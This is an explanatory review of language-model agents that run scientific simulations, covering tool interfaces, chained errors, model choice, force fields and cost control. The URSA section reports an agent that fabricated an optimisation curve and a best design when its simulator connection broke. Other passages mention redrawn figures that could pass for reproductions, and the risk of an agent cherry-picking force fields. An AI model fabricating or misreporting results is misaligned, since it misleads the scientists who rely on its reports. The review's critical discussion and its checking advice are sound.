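Nineteen of the 21 final parameter sets lay in one region, which covered between 15% and 38% of each parameter's allowed range. Their sliding friction, for example, was between 0.42 and 0.57. But one GPT-6.1-sol session met all three targets with a friction of 0.90. A calibration with four adjustable parameters and only three targets can have more than one solution, so two passing calibrations could give different predictions when somebody uses the sand model for another purpose.

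### Giving a model knowledge of a package

A general-purpose model has seen few examples of many specialised packages. PFC, a commercial program in the same study, has thousands of commands, and they change between versions. If a model writes a command from memory that doesn't exist, the program stops with a message, but if the command exists and does something other than what the model intended, the program may give no warning.

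**Documentation retrieval** lets the agent look up commands. Han and colleagues provide one tool that searches the manual by keyword and another that opens it level by level, from a list of categories to a single command. In their example, finding out how to set a particle's velocity took 3,381 tokens, or 1.4% of the command documentation. The only session that never opened the documentation was the only one that failed. It used five of its 12 submissions on wrong calls before it produced a first curve.

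Lei and colleagues have a separate agent search the documentation and return only the answer, so irrelevant pages don't fill the executor's context. The executor first writes its code from memory and can ask for documentation only when it is checking the result. This saves tokens, but if a command runs but does the wrong thing, only a later check of the physics can reveal the error.

**Tool interfaces** let a model operate software through a fixed set of actions. The common standard is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). A program called a server offers the tools, and any agent that supports the protocol can connect to it. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the server describes each tool with a name, a description and a schema that lists the parameters the tool expects. The model picks a tool and fills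 in the parameters, then the server performs the action and returns the result.

A battery server could offer a tool called "run diffusion simulation", with parameters for the salt, concentration, starting arrangement and temperature. If the schema accepts only 300 K, an agent can't use this tool to run a simulation at 330 K. But the schema can't ensure that the agent picks the right salt, and an agent that can also run shell commands can bypass the tool.

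Han and colleagues use seven tools rather than declaring every PFC command as a separate tool, which would fill the model's context with thousands of descriptions. These are the two for documentation and five that run code, submit long simulations, check on them, stop them and list past ones. The latest version of the Model Context Protocol, announced on its blog in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), no longer keeps a hidden session between calls. A server that needs to continue earlier work can give the model an identifier to send back with the next call. For a simulation, this could be a job number, which would then appear in the log of each call.

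**Separate knowledge bases** keep what is specific to a package apart from the steps that all simulations share. Meng, Bocanegra Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *FermiLink*, describe an open-source system with knowledge bases for more than 150 scientific packages. It supplies information in four layers:

1. The system loads the knowledge base of the package that suits the request.
2. The agent reads a short guide with compressed tutorials and a map of the source code. FermiLink's *install* page says that this guide also highlights common pitfalls.
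3. The agent uses the map to open the source files it needs.
4. Users can add working procedures from published papers or their own unpublished work.

Meng and colleagues asked the system to reproduce 132 published figures using 44 packages. It reproduced 74 of them (56%) with new simulations, and 30 of these agreed closely with the originals. For another 44 figures, it ran no simulation and redrew the figure from released data or from values extracted from the published image. It could not produce the remaining 14. A reader who compared only the pictures might mistake a redrawn figure for an excellent reproduction.

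Meng and colleagues also ran the coding agent Codex without FermiLink on the 21 chemistry tasks. FermiLink clearly improved the outcome on five of them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the knowledge bases, because FermiLink also prepares the software and manages long jobs.

An agent can follow good documentation and still get a wrong result. In one case, a paper and the QuTiP package used definitions of the spectral density of a quantum system's surroundings that differed by a factor of two. FermiLink is designed to follow the package faithfully, so it could not reproduce the paper's result correctly until somebody noticed the difference. Meng and colleagues use the case to show why expert guidance matters.

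### How errors add up over several steps

Suppose the battery pipeline has eight steps, each with the same chance p of being right, and the errors are independent. All eight are then right with probability p⁸. At 90% per step, this is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so more than half of the runs contain an error somewhere. At 97.5% it is about 0.82. For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to be right about 98.7% of the time. (The 90% and 97.5% are borrowed from Acharya and colleagues only to show the arithmetic, since they measured routing and replies, not correct scientific steps.)

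A repair loop, which checks a step and repeats it if the check fails, can raise these figures considerably. Let d be the share of failures that the check notices. If the check never rejects correct work and the agent gets one retry, the chance that a step ends up right is

p + (1 − p) × d × p.

With p = 90%, this gives:

| Failures the check notices | One step right | All eight steps right |
|---|---|---|
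| None | 90% | 43% |
| Half | 94.5% | 64% |
| All | 99% | 92% |

Extra retries add little when the check misses half of the failures, so improving the check would help more. Even with unlimited retries, all eight steps would be right only 65% of the time, because the pipeline doesn't repeat a step that passes the check.

MarkovSim has such a loop. It builds each step on a temporary copy of the model and checks for errors from the solver. It then reads properties back from the model and inspects a rendered image before accepting the step. One step in one run took four attempts. In 16 of 18 runs on six benchmark problems, the final value was within 10% of the published one.

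FermiLink corrected a less obvious error. Its agent had to fit a curve to measure how quickly a mixed state of light and matter loses energy. It first fitted the whole curve, noticed that most of the results for one model disagreed with a separate estimate from the spectrum, and then fitted only the tail. Codex without FermiLink kept the fit to the whole curve and reported a wrong trend. Fitting the wrong part of the MSD curve in the battery example is a similar mistake, and a second way of estimating D could expose it too.

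The formula assumes that a retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. If the agent has misunderstood something, it will probably make the same mistake again. In all three of its sessions, GPT-6.1-sol set up its simulation so that the loading walls didn't move, a mistake no other model made. It noticed and fixed the problem each time, because walls that don't move are easy to spot in the data.

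A misunderstanding of the question can be much harder to detect. Suppose the battery group gives its concentrations in moles per litre of solution, and the planning agent passes them on as moles per kilogram of solvent. All 18 boxes then contain the wrong amount of salt. A reviewer working from the same plan will approve them, and repeating the runs will give the same values of D within statistical error.

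A chain can succeed more often when its steps share errors than when they fail independently. In the extreme case, one misunderstanding occurs in 10% of runs and spoils all eight steps, so the whole chain is right 90% of the time, compared with 43% if each step failed independently 10% of the time. But the steps in a bad run then agree with each other, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Comparing repeated runs can miss shared errors too. If three agents each make an error 10% of the time independently, all three are wrong in one case out of 1,000. If the error comes from a misunderstanding they share, all three could be wrong in one case out of ten.

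A reviewer that runs on a different model may avoid a habit like GPT-6.1-sol's, but it won't help with the concentration error unless it also sees the original question.

### Checking the assignments

The software should log each assignment as it happens, including the exact text of the subtask, the available executors, the one chosen, the model and its version, and each tool call with its result. An agent's later summary can't replace this log. In the FermiLink tests, for example, a list of tool calls would show that an agent had redrawn a figure without running any simulation.

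Before relying on a supervisor, a group should test it on questions that people have labelled with the right executor. The questions should be in users' own words, and some should contain misleading terms. For example, "Run the analysis job on start 2 again" belongs to the battery pipeline's analysis agent, although "run" and "job" suggest the simulation executor. *AgentGate* (2026) includes such cases in its routing benchmark, along with requests that the router should escalate. It scores the choice of agent separately from the arguments passed to that agent, which would show whether the supervisor passed on the 300 K temperature.

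A router's accuracy should also be measured separately for each executor. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), 289 of 351 test requests were for the same agent. A router that sent every request to that agent would be right 82% of the time but would misroute every request meant for the other three.

An agent's description of its own skills is poor evidence of what it can do. *EAIR* (2026) tested a router that had to assign document reviews when only one agent could read the governing policy. The router passed over that agent in 149 of 240 cases, mostly choosing a generalist instead. The agent with the policy found the decisive clause in 84% of its reviews, compared with 35% for the generalist. Supervisors should therefore be given descriptions based on test results and the tools each agent actually has.

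A strong model is most useful for tasks where later steps can't correct a mistake. In the battery pipeline, these tasks are turning the question into a specification, choosing the force field and deciding which part of the MSD curve to fit. A cheaper model can write the LAMMPS input files, because many of its errors will crash the program and a script can catch the rest by comparing the files with the plan. In two-stage routing, the first stage needs the most care. When Gillespie and Perry had a model choose among groups of tools before choosing a tool, its selection included a correct group only 83% of the time, and the second stage could not recover when it didn't.

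A strong model is also useful as a reviewer. Lei and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review the work of the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of the human engineer, and a system called Paimon similarly uses strong critics to check the work of cheap executors. If the group later changes a model or rewrites an executor's description, it should run the labelled questions again, since either change can alter where requests go.

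## Choosing which simulation to run

The checklist for the battery question lists the 18 runs but leaves open how to simulate the liquid. An agent or a person still has to choose:

- the kind of model, including where the forces between the atoms come from
- the fidelity, meaning how closely the simulation reproduces the real system (higher fidelity usually takes more computing time)
- the parameters, such as the time step and the size of the box
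- the next run, once the first results are in.

A poor choice of simulation rarely stops the program. All 18 runs can finish with force formulas that suit a different liquid, and the final table will look as convincing as it would with the right ones.

### Where the forces come from

In the battery example, the kind of model and much of its fidelity depend on how the program gets the forces.

| Source of the forces | What it can show about lithium diffusion | Main weakness |
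|---|---|---|
| Quantum calculation | How lithium binds to the molecules around it, and whether bonds break | Runs are too short to give a reliable D in most liquids |
| Machine-learned potential, a model that predicts forces after training on many quantum calculations | D, if the training data cover these salts and concentrations | Forces may be wrong for mixtures unlike the training data |
| Classical force field | D in large boxes, over long times and from many starts | The formulas leave out some of the physics |

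The quantum calculation gives the most accurate forces but would be a poor way to measure D here. *Influence of Exchange-Correlation Functionals and Neural Network Architectures on Li$^+$-Ion Conductivity* (2025) compares quantum and machine-learned simulations of a solid electrolyte over 15 picoseconds (1 ps is 10⁻¹² s). If D in the battery liquid is 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s, the MSD after 15 ps is 6Dt = 0.9 Å². A typical lithium ion has moved less than 1 Å by then and is still among its original neighbours, so the MSD curve may not have become straight yet.

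Machine-learned potentials are meant to close this gap. *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields* (2026) describes the goal as quantum accuracy in large simulations of, in principle, any material. Many of these potentials calculate the force on an atom only from nearby atoms, but charged ions also act on each other over long distances. *Active learning and explicit electrostatics enable accurate modeling of electrolytes* (2025) cites evidence that adding the long-range forces explicitly gives smaller errors and a more realistic arrangement of solvent around each ion. The largest learned potentials can also be too slow for simulating diffusion. *Distilling Large-Scale Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to Predict Long-Timescale Electrolyte Transport Properties* (2026) addresses this with distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a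 large one.

Since the battery group needs 18 long runs, a classical force field is a reasonable first choice. But many classical force fields give each ion a fixed charge and often bind lithium too tightly to its neighbours, which makes D too low. The comparison is still correct if this error is equally large for both salts, but the pipeline may report the wrong salt as faster if the error is larger for one.

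### When simulators disagree

Epidemiologists face a similar choice, because different models of the same epidemic can give very different forecasts. Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026), in *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, present MechSim, a group of agents that studies how each simulator works before recommending one. The agents receive four things:

- a task 𝒯, such as choosing a simulator for a forecast
- a set of simulators 𝒮 = {s₁, …, sₙ}
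- a context Ω, which describes the real situation, including the population and how people behave
- a corpus 𝒟 of scientific papers and reports (no relation to the diffusion coefficient).

Each simulator produces an output yᵢ = sᵢ(x, θᵢ, fᵢ), where x is the starting condition, θᵢ the simulator's parameters and fᵢ its internal logic. The parameters are uncertain, so MechSim uses the observed data to estimate a range of plausible values for each simulator's parameters. An agent also draws a graph for each simulator showing which variables affect which others, and lists the simulator's assumptions. Other agents rerun the simulators with changed assumptions and look for support in the corpus. A verification agent sends back any explanation it can't trace to this material.

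To score a choice, Yang and colleagues wait for the real outcome and calculate the regret:

Regret = RMSE(ŝ) − min RMSE(s)

RMSE is the root-mean-square error, which measures how far off the forecasts were. The symbol ŝ stands for the chosen simulator, and the minimum is the error of the best simulator in the set. A regret of zero means the agents picked the best simulator.

The COVID-19 test used six simulators to forecast weekly deaths four weeks ahead, over 60 weeks. The other tests forecast retail demand and measles cases. This table gives MechSim's regret for its first choice, with the best of three rival methods in brackets.

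| Forecast | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 2.04 (2.59) | 2.16 (2.38) | 1.65 (1.76) |
| Retail demand | 4.25 (5.42) | 0.47 (0.54) | 0.24 (0.59) |
| Measles | 1.69 (1.93) | 0.70 (0.55) | 1.13 (1.87) |

MechSim had the lowest regret in eight of these nine cases. However, all three rivals were also language-model methods, and none used the obvious baseline of picking the simulator with the smallest error so far. In the retail results, every rival's regret with Claude is ten times its regret with DeepSeek, after rounding (6.17 and 0.62, for example). That looks like a difference in scale, so it is safer not to compare the two columns.

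Regret also compares a simulator only with the others in the set. If all the force fields available to the battery pipeline are bad, an agent can have zero regret and still give the wrong answer. Unlike a forecast, that answer can't be checked against a later outcome unless somebody measures D in the laboratory.

### Picking a force field from a database

Researchers publish ready-made force fields, also called interatomic potentials, and a material can have dozens. *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (Somasundaram, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Los Alamos National Laboratory that goes through all the candidates for a material in a repository at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has 101 for copper. A language model summarises how useful each potential would be for the requested simulation, using a separate call for each one.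 In a final call, it reads all the summaries, picks a potential and writes a rationale.

The task was to calculate how copper's energy changes with volume at absolute zero. The agent picked a potential from 2001. Given the same prompt, the Argonne system of Vriza and colleagues picked one from 1986. Somasundaram and colleagues consider both suitable but prefer the newer one because its developers fitted it to more data and tested it on compressed copper. They did not compare the two potentials' results for this task, so the example shows only that the agent's choice was better documented and perhaps better.

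The Argonne tests provide even less evidence about how well the agent chooses a potential, because the human expert used the potential files that the agent had already selected. The system's results matched the expert's almost perfectly, and for five of six materials the energy that holds the atoms together was identical in every printed digit. This match shows that the agent can run a calculation correctly once it has a potential.

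Vriza and colleagues say that the potential influences all the computed properties the most and that choosing it requires human scientific oversight. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI agents assisted end-to-end materials simulations* describes the same system as helping novice users, who are the least able to provide that oversight.

### Parameters from papers, and parameters nobody specified

An agent can often take its settings from a published study. *SIMAGENTS* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 41 published cosmological simulations. A physics agent reads only the paper and extracts the settings. A software agent reads only the manual of the simulation program, MP-Gadget, and checks whether the settings are complete and valid. The two agents then exchange corrections, and two rounds gave the best results.

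| Method, all with GPT-4 | F1 score | Wrong values per simulation | Settings for the wrong type of simulation | Invented settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 93.64 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Two identical agents | 94.95 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| SimAgents | 98.67 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The F1 score combines the share of extracted settings that are correct with the share of required settings that the system found. One wrong value can spoil a whole simulation, and even at a score of 98.67, about 37% of the simulations would contain at least one if the wrong values were scattered at random. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the system got about three values wrong per simulation.

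Zhang and colleagues give an example of one such error, in which a paper stated the width of the simulated region as 100 megaparsecs but the program took widths in kiloparsecs. Entering 100 instead of 100,000 made the region a thousand times too narrow. The simulation still ran, but it produced a completely different pattern of matter.

Even perfect extraction only reproduces what an earlier study did. If the battery pipeline copies its settings from a paper on a similar electrolyte at 350 K, the run length may be too short at 300 K, where the ions move more slowly. Settings such as run length and time step also depend on how accurate the answer needs to be. *SimulCost* (2026) separately tests how well a language model can find settings that reach a low, medium or high accuracy target with as little computation as possible.

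When a request doesn't specify the procedure, the agent chooses one. Somasundaram and colleagues asked their agent for the melting point of aluminium, using the same potential each time. A one-sentence request for the "2-phase method", which puts solid and liquid in the same box, gave 868 ± 5 K. A longer prompt that described the method step by step gave a value between 947 and 950 K. LAVA, a conventional toolkit, gave 934 ± 20 K.

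They attribute the low result to the language model's lack of knowledge about the method. Changing the procedure moved the answer by about 80 K, so the ±5 K uncertainty did not capture the problem. Similarly, a small statistical error in D would not be good evidence that the battery pipeline had chosen a sound procedure.

### When a run is worth its cost

A good next run is one that is likely to reduce the uncertainty about the answer by a large amount for its cost:

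value of a run = (U − E[U after the run]) / cost

U is the current uncertainty, for example the probability of naming the wrong salt. E[U after the run] is the average uncertainty that would remain after the run, weighting each possible result by its probability.

Suppose that D for one salt has a statistical error of 5% after three starts, and that the choice of force field adds an independent uncertainty of 20%. The combined uncertainty is √(5² + 20²) = 20.6%. Three more starts would double the computing but reduce the statistical error only to 3.5% and the total only to 20.3%. Runs with a different force field would address the larger uncertainty. The calculation is different for a comparison between the salts, because an error that affects both equally cancels out.

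The group can also quickly rule out some runs without using probabilities. If it would choose the same salt whatever a run returned, that run is worthless for this question.

Calculating the value of each candidate run exactly requires a probability for every result it could produce. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for tuning simulations that need a lot of computing time, approximates a similar calculation. It fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to pick the next one, although it usually aims to find the best setting. The language-model agents below replace this calculation with written reasoning, so their choices depend on how well the language model predicts what a run will reveal.

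### Trying a cheap approximation first

AgenticTuner, the cosmology system of Tirapongprasert and Ho, has to find settings that reproduce a target curve showing how strongly matter clusters at different scales. The full simulation has 12 adjustable parameters. Five describe the universe as a whole, and seven describe the effects of stars and black holes. Each cycle goes as follows:

1. Ordinary software starts a fresh copy of the agent, which knows about earlier trials only from files.
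2. The agent reads the lab notebook, the past results and a guide that explains which parameter to change for which mismatch.
3. It can try out the five cosmological parameters in CAMB, a program that approximates the curve in seconds, as often as it likes.
4. It writes down its reasons and submits one full simulation.
5. The software scores the result and either stops or starts the next cycle.

The score is the average squared mismatch with the target, measured against the expected noise:

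χ̃² = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ(simulated) − Pᵢ(target))² / σᵢ²

Here n is the number of points on the curve and σᵢ is the expected noise at each point. The search stops when χ̃² falls below 1 or the agent has used up a fixed budget of processor hours.

CAMB can't represent winds from galaxies or the effects of black holes. According to the agent's instructions, a wrong value for the overall strength of clustering can imitate these effects, so a good match in CAMB alone proves little. In the battery example, a classical force field could serve the same purpose as CAMB. It could show with little computation at which concentration the two salts are closest, and the group could then run its machine-learned simulations there. But the force field might miss a difference that depends on physics left out of its formulas.

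Across 20 experiments, the agent needed a median of 8.5 full simulations, compared with 17.5 for Bayesian optimisation. The middle 68% of results ran from 6.0 to 14.1 for the agent and from 14.4 to 24.2 for the optimiser, so the advantage is unlikely to be luck. Tirapongprasert and Ho chose this optimiser because it needed the fewest trials of the several they tried. However, the agent had the guide, the source code and CAMB, while the optimiser had none of these and began with five random trials. The researchers have not yet removed these aids one at a time, so nobody knows how much of the gain comes from the language model. Starting the optimiser from the best CAMB match would make the comparison fairer.

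The agent can reach the target without finding the true parameters, because different combinations produce the same curve. It usually changed only two to five of the 12 parameters, and some ended up further from their true values than they had started. Each trial also has its own random noise, so a lucky trial could end the search early. Repeating the final settings with a new random seed would show whether this had happened.

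### Avoiding unproductive simulations

*URSA* (Grosskopf, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2025) starts from the complaint that many simulations on large supercomputers teach scientists nothing. Its agents had to design a five-layer fusion capsule that releases as many neutrons as possible. One group of agents read a paper on similar capsules and then debated a first design. Another agent then ran a simulation program called Helios and was repeatedly asked for an even higher yield.

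The agents found a near-optimal design in fewer than 10 simulations. Bayesian optimisation needed 47 in the best of four attempts that began with 10 random designs, and 65 in an attempt that began with 50. (The paper says this last attempt took 18 runs after the initial 50, which would make 68.) The agents made only three attempts, and their prompt told them what yield they should be able to reach. Much of the reduction probably came from skipping the random designs, which a person who had read the same paper as the agents would also have skipped.

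During development, the connection to Helios broke. The agent noted that it couldn't use the program, then wrote a summary with a plausible optimisation curve and an invented best design. This search would have ranked as the most efficient if judged only by how few simulations it ran. Before crediting an agent with saving runs, a checker should confirm from the cluster's own log that the runs it reports took place.

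### Changing one thing at a time

Simulations can also serve as controlled experiments. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) built a system with AstraZeneca for processes that crystallise drugs. The agents start from the current process settings, change one setting while keeping the rest fixed, and compare the simulated results before and after the change.

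Two senior specialists reviewed the system's work on five tasks. They judged 94% of its simulation calls appropriate, but it made only 64% of the calls they considered necessary. Without the agent that first analyses what the user needs, only 65% of the system's calls were appropriate, though it made slightly more of the necessary ones (69%). The agent therefore prevented inappropriate calls but did not help the system make more of the necessary ones.

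The simulations confirmed 76% of the full system's hypotheses, compared with 45% when the requirements agent was removed. Xia and colleagues treat a high confirmation rate as a sign of good reasoning. It is a doubtful target for choosing runs, because an agent can raise it by testing only what it already knows, and a run whose result is certain beforehand has no value under the rule above.

In one task, a user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. GPT-4o without the simulator suggested cooling more slowly. The full system compared 3.0 °C per hour with the current 5.25 °C per hour, found that faster cooling gave larger crystals, and recommended going above 5.25. The simulation corrected the direction of the advice, but the system tested no rate above 5.25, so it needed at least one more run at a higher rate to find which one gives 50 micrometres.

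Changing one setting at a time can also miss effects that depend on two settings together. If the battery pipeline compared the salts at only one concentration, then varied the concentration for only one salt, it could not find out whether the same salt is faster at every concentration. The 18-run plan avoids this because it includes every combination of settings.

### Checking the choice

Before each run starts, the agent should write down why it chose that simulation, what result it expects, and what the group would do if the result were different. A reason written after the result is much weaker evidence, because a language model can justify almost any outcome. AgenticTuner's notebook enforces recording the reason before the run. *ChatAtom* (2026), whose orchestrator selects the potential itself, comes with a record of every iteration of an autonomous series of simulations.

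The note should also name the best rejected alternative. The copper agent's printed rationale lists the merits of the winning potential but mentions no runner-up. Merits are easy to find, even for a deliberately "fictional" copper potential. One of the 101 summaries gives four reasons to use such a potential before warning that it may not match real copper. For the battery, a useful note that a chemist can check quickly might read: "All 18 runs use a classical force field instead of the machine-learned potential, because the potential's training data do not include the highest concentration."

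The last check is whether the conclusion holds when the method changes. MechSim reruns a simulator with one assumption changed and compares the average outputs. The solid electrolyte study trained six force fields, one for each pairing of two approximations in the quantum calculations with three neural network designs, so the effects of the two choices can be separated.

The battery group could repeat one start of each mixture with a second force field, which takes six runs. The values of D will probably change, but the group needs to know whether the same salt is still faster at each concentration. If the order reverses at any concentration, more starts can show whether the reversal is due to chance. If it stays reversed, the report should state that the answer depends on the force field. The second force field should differ in an assumption that matters, such as fixed charges, since two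 similar force fields may share the same error.

The group should choose the second method before seeing the first results, and the run record should list every method tried. Otherwise an agent could try force fields until one gives the expected answer, then present that one as the obvious choice.

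## Estimating and limiting the cost

The battery group now has a list of 18 runs, plus six more if it wants to repeat one start of each mixture with a second force field. Before anything starts, it should estimate what the answer will cost. There are four kinds of cost:

- language-model calls, which the model's owner usually charges for by the token
- computing time for the simulations
- checking, which may need more model calls and more simulations
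- expert hours spent writing instructions, approving plans and reading results.

Their proportions vary widely, so the costs of one pipeline are a poor guide to those of another.

### Where the money and time go

In three complete test runs of the genomics system of Balis and colleagues, model calls cost less than $0.001 per query and took 11 to 15 seconds, or 0.2% to 2.2% of the elapsed time. Running the workflow took 82% to 97%, and setting up the cluster and its data took most of the rest. The calls cost little because they used an inexpensive model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, only to fill in a short form. Balis and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 30 to 50 minutes to prepare one of these queries by hand, compared with 106 seconds for the system. Their comparison leaves out the time experts spend writing the Skills and approving the plan.

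*MatHarness* (2026) describes agents that used quantum calculations to study copper-zinc catalysts. The calculations took about 970 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour). The developers estimate that the model calls cost tens of dollars at most, but this figure is rough because nobody kept a central count of tokens. It also seems to leave out the agent that carried out the research over several weeks, since it lists only calls for planning, audits, literature checks and writing.

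*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of a machine-learning project in which four agents spent 104 hours improving a small language model. The GPU time cost about $10,800 at rental prices, and the agents' model calls cost $1,074, or 9% of the total. Testing the trained models took 22% of the available GPU-hours and so cost more than twice as much as the model calls.

Model calls can also be the larger expense. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (Kim, 2026), 16 copies of one agent searched a database of 12,499 porous crystals for the best material for storing methane. Each copy could use up to 1,610 CPU-hours and $280 of model calls. Twelve stopped because they had spent the $280. At an assumed 5 cents per CPU-hour, each copy's full computing allowance would have cost about $80. In a trial phase, 59% of the model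 spending went on cache reads, the charge for text the model has already processed and reuses at the next step. A budget based only on new text would leave out this charge.

Few projects record how many hours experts spend on them. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports one to two hours of oversight a day during the active phases of a ten-week project that used about 2,400 GPU-hours. If the project was active every working day, oversight took 50 to 100 hours in total.

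### Whether longer runs give better papers

The agents that Lee and colleagues tested took 1,942.81 hours to produce 135 follow-up papers, an average of 14.4 hours each. An automated judge graded them all in 62.95 hours, or about 28 minutes per paper. Grading was this quick partly because scientists had already set out what each paper had to achieve and corrected the grading criteria by hand.

The runs had no time limit, so Lee and colleagues could examine whether longer runs produced better papers. They used Somers' D, which is the share of pairs of runs in which the longer run scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower. A value of 1 means the longer run always scored higher, and −1 means it always scored lower. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

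| Comparison | Integrity criteria | Research criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Different agents, same topic | −0.31 (−0.45 to −0.17) | −0.32 (−0.45 to −0.19) |
| Same agent, different topics | −0.02 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.06 (−0.26 to 0.14) |

The first row compares different models, so the link between longer runs and worse papers doesn't show that extra time makes papers worse. The slowest models were also among the weakest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran for a median of 19.5 hours and met 52% of the research criteria, while GPT-5.6-Sol ran for 2.9 hours and met 75%. Stopping DeepSeek-V4-Pro after three hours would not make its papers as good as GPT-5.6-Sol's.

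The second row avoids this problem and shows no clear relationship. But an agent may take longer on harder topics, which could hide a benefit from the extra time. A better test would give the same agent the same topic several times with different time limits.

Kim's experiment comes closer to this, because all 16 agents used the same model and had the same task. Twelve of them stated how many crystals they had screened. The number screened had almost no rank correlation with how many of the ten best materials they reported (0.10, where 1 is a perfect match). Twelve agents are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from screening more.

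In Zhou and colleagues' project, more spending raised scores, but with diminishing returns. The team's best score reached about 60 out of 100 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more. A group should therefore decide beforehand how accurate its answer needs to be, and stop once it reaches that accuracy.

### Estimating from a pilot run

Only five of Kim's 16 agents estimated how much computing their plans would need, so the pipeline should require an estimate. The most reliable estimates come from a pilot run, a short or coarse simulation used to measure computing use and test the setup.

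If the battery group's pilot shows that a full run will take 20 node-hours, the 18 runs will need 18 × 20 = 360 node-hours. The six runs with a second force field will add 120, if its forces take equally long to compute. The pilot should use the mixture likely to take the longest and time runs of two different lengths. The difference between the two timings is the time taken by the extra simulation steps, without the fixed start-up time that would otherwise inflate the estimate.

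The estimate also needs an allowance for extensions and repeats. *MatHarness* reports 58 of its 191 quantum calculations, and the others included tests and restarts. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested their system Paimon on lithium-ion diffusion in liquid electrolytes, using about 12 GPU-hours per run. Their procedure extends a run by a nanosecond of simulation if the MSD curve is not straight enough, which happened in at least seven of 30 runs. If the battery group adds 25% for such cases, its budget for the 18 runs becomes 450 node-hours.

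A pipeline that works with large datasets can measure the data instead of running a pilot. The system of Balis and colleagues does this before it builds the final workflow graph. For HBB, the gene involved in sickle cell disease, the provisional plan had 66 parallel jobs, but the data had only 136 rows, so the final graph had one job. For the much larger HLA region, the number of jobs fell from 100 to 51.

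The system also downloaded 1.69 GB for six regions instead of 21.6 GB, or 92% less. This reduction comes mainly from a Skill with instructions to extract only the requested region from each chromosome file, though Balis and colleagues credit it to building the graph late. For a study of whole chromosomes, the system would still have to download everything.

### Cost per accepted result

A low price per attempt can be misleading, because failed attempts cost money too. Suppose each attempt costs c and a share p of attempts pass the checks. Then N attempts cost N × c and give N × p accepted results, so

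cost per accepted result = c / p.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses this ratio to compare language models and treats the cost as infinite if no attempt passes. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, includes the cost of human review in c. For a simulation pipeline, c should also include the cost of computing time.

This table compares two models on one battery run, using invented prices and pass rates. It assumes that a node-hour costs $1 and that an expert paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each attempt.

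| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per attempt | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Computing per attempt | $20 | $20 |
| Expert check per attempt | $15 | $15 |
| Attempts that pass | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per accepted result, model calls only | $0.40 | $2.22 |
| Cost per accepted result, everything | $70.40 | $41.11 |

The cheap model has a tenth of the strong model's price but costs 71% more per accepted result, because each failure wastes $35 of computing and expert time. If an automatic check caught every faulty setup before the simulation started, a failure would waste only the model calls. The cheap model would then cost $0.40 + $35 = $35.40 per accepted result and the strong one $37.22. A cheap model also doesn't always have a low pass rate. In the seven-model test with simulated sand, the cheapest one succeeded every time.

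The ratio counts every result that passes the checks, including any that are wrong. A lenient check therefore raises p and makes an error-prone model look economical.

The formula also assumes that every task is equally likely to succeed. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) calculates the cost when half the tasks succeed 90% of the time and the other half 10%. With one attempt each, half of all tasks succeed, at a cost of 2c per success. Retrying the failures once raises the success rate only to 59%, because most of them are hard tasks. Average spending rises to 1.5c per task, or about 2.5c per success.

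Huang found the same pattern in records of a coding agent on 500 programming tasks. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the success rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per success from $0.70 to $1.32. The fourth attempt cost about $10 for each additional success. Each attempt started without any information from the previous failure, so an agent that can read the error message may do better. Before allowing another retry, a group should compare the cost of one more success with what that success is worth, since the average cost per success understates the cost of the last ones.

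### Approval before spending

Once there is an estimate, the pipeline should pause until a person approves it. At this point, Balis and colleagues' system shows the scientist the number of tasks, the expected peak storage and the projected running time. The battery group would also want to see the 360 node-hours, the allowance for repeats and the limit on model calls.

Asking a person to approve the whole batch once is better than asking them to approve every command. NERSC, a US national computing centre, warns in its guidance on AI coding tools about "approval fatigue", in which people have to approve so many routine actions that their approval no longer means much.

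Some clusters restrict how agents may run jobs. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy forbids agents to submit or change jobs without the user's explicit approval, and prohibits autonomous iterative workflows. An agent on that cluster isn't allowed to read an error message, edit the script and resubmit the job by itself, although many simulation pipelines depend on this loop. The university's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* adds that safeguards written only into a prompt don't count as human oversight.

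Other centres allow more but hold the user accountable. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* tells users to have their agents set an explicit time limit for every job, in case an agent starts one and loses track of it. CHTC, a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin, states that "the agent did it" does not remove responsibility for excessive use. A group should read its own cluster's rules before designing the pipeline, because they may determine which steps need a person.

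### A cap outside the agent's control

A budget has to be enforced, because an agent can overspend even when told to be economical. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for AI research agents, a separate service checks the remaining budget before each paid operation. When the budget runs out, the service blocks further operations and stops any training run in progress. *Scientist World* (2026) enforces four limits outside the agent: the total computing, the amount in use at once, the kinds of resources and the length of each job. AgenticTuner, the cosmology system, stops after a fixed budget of processor hours.

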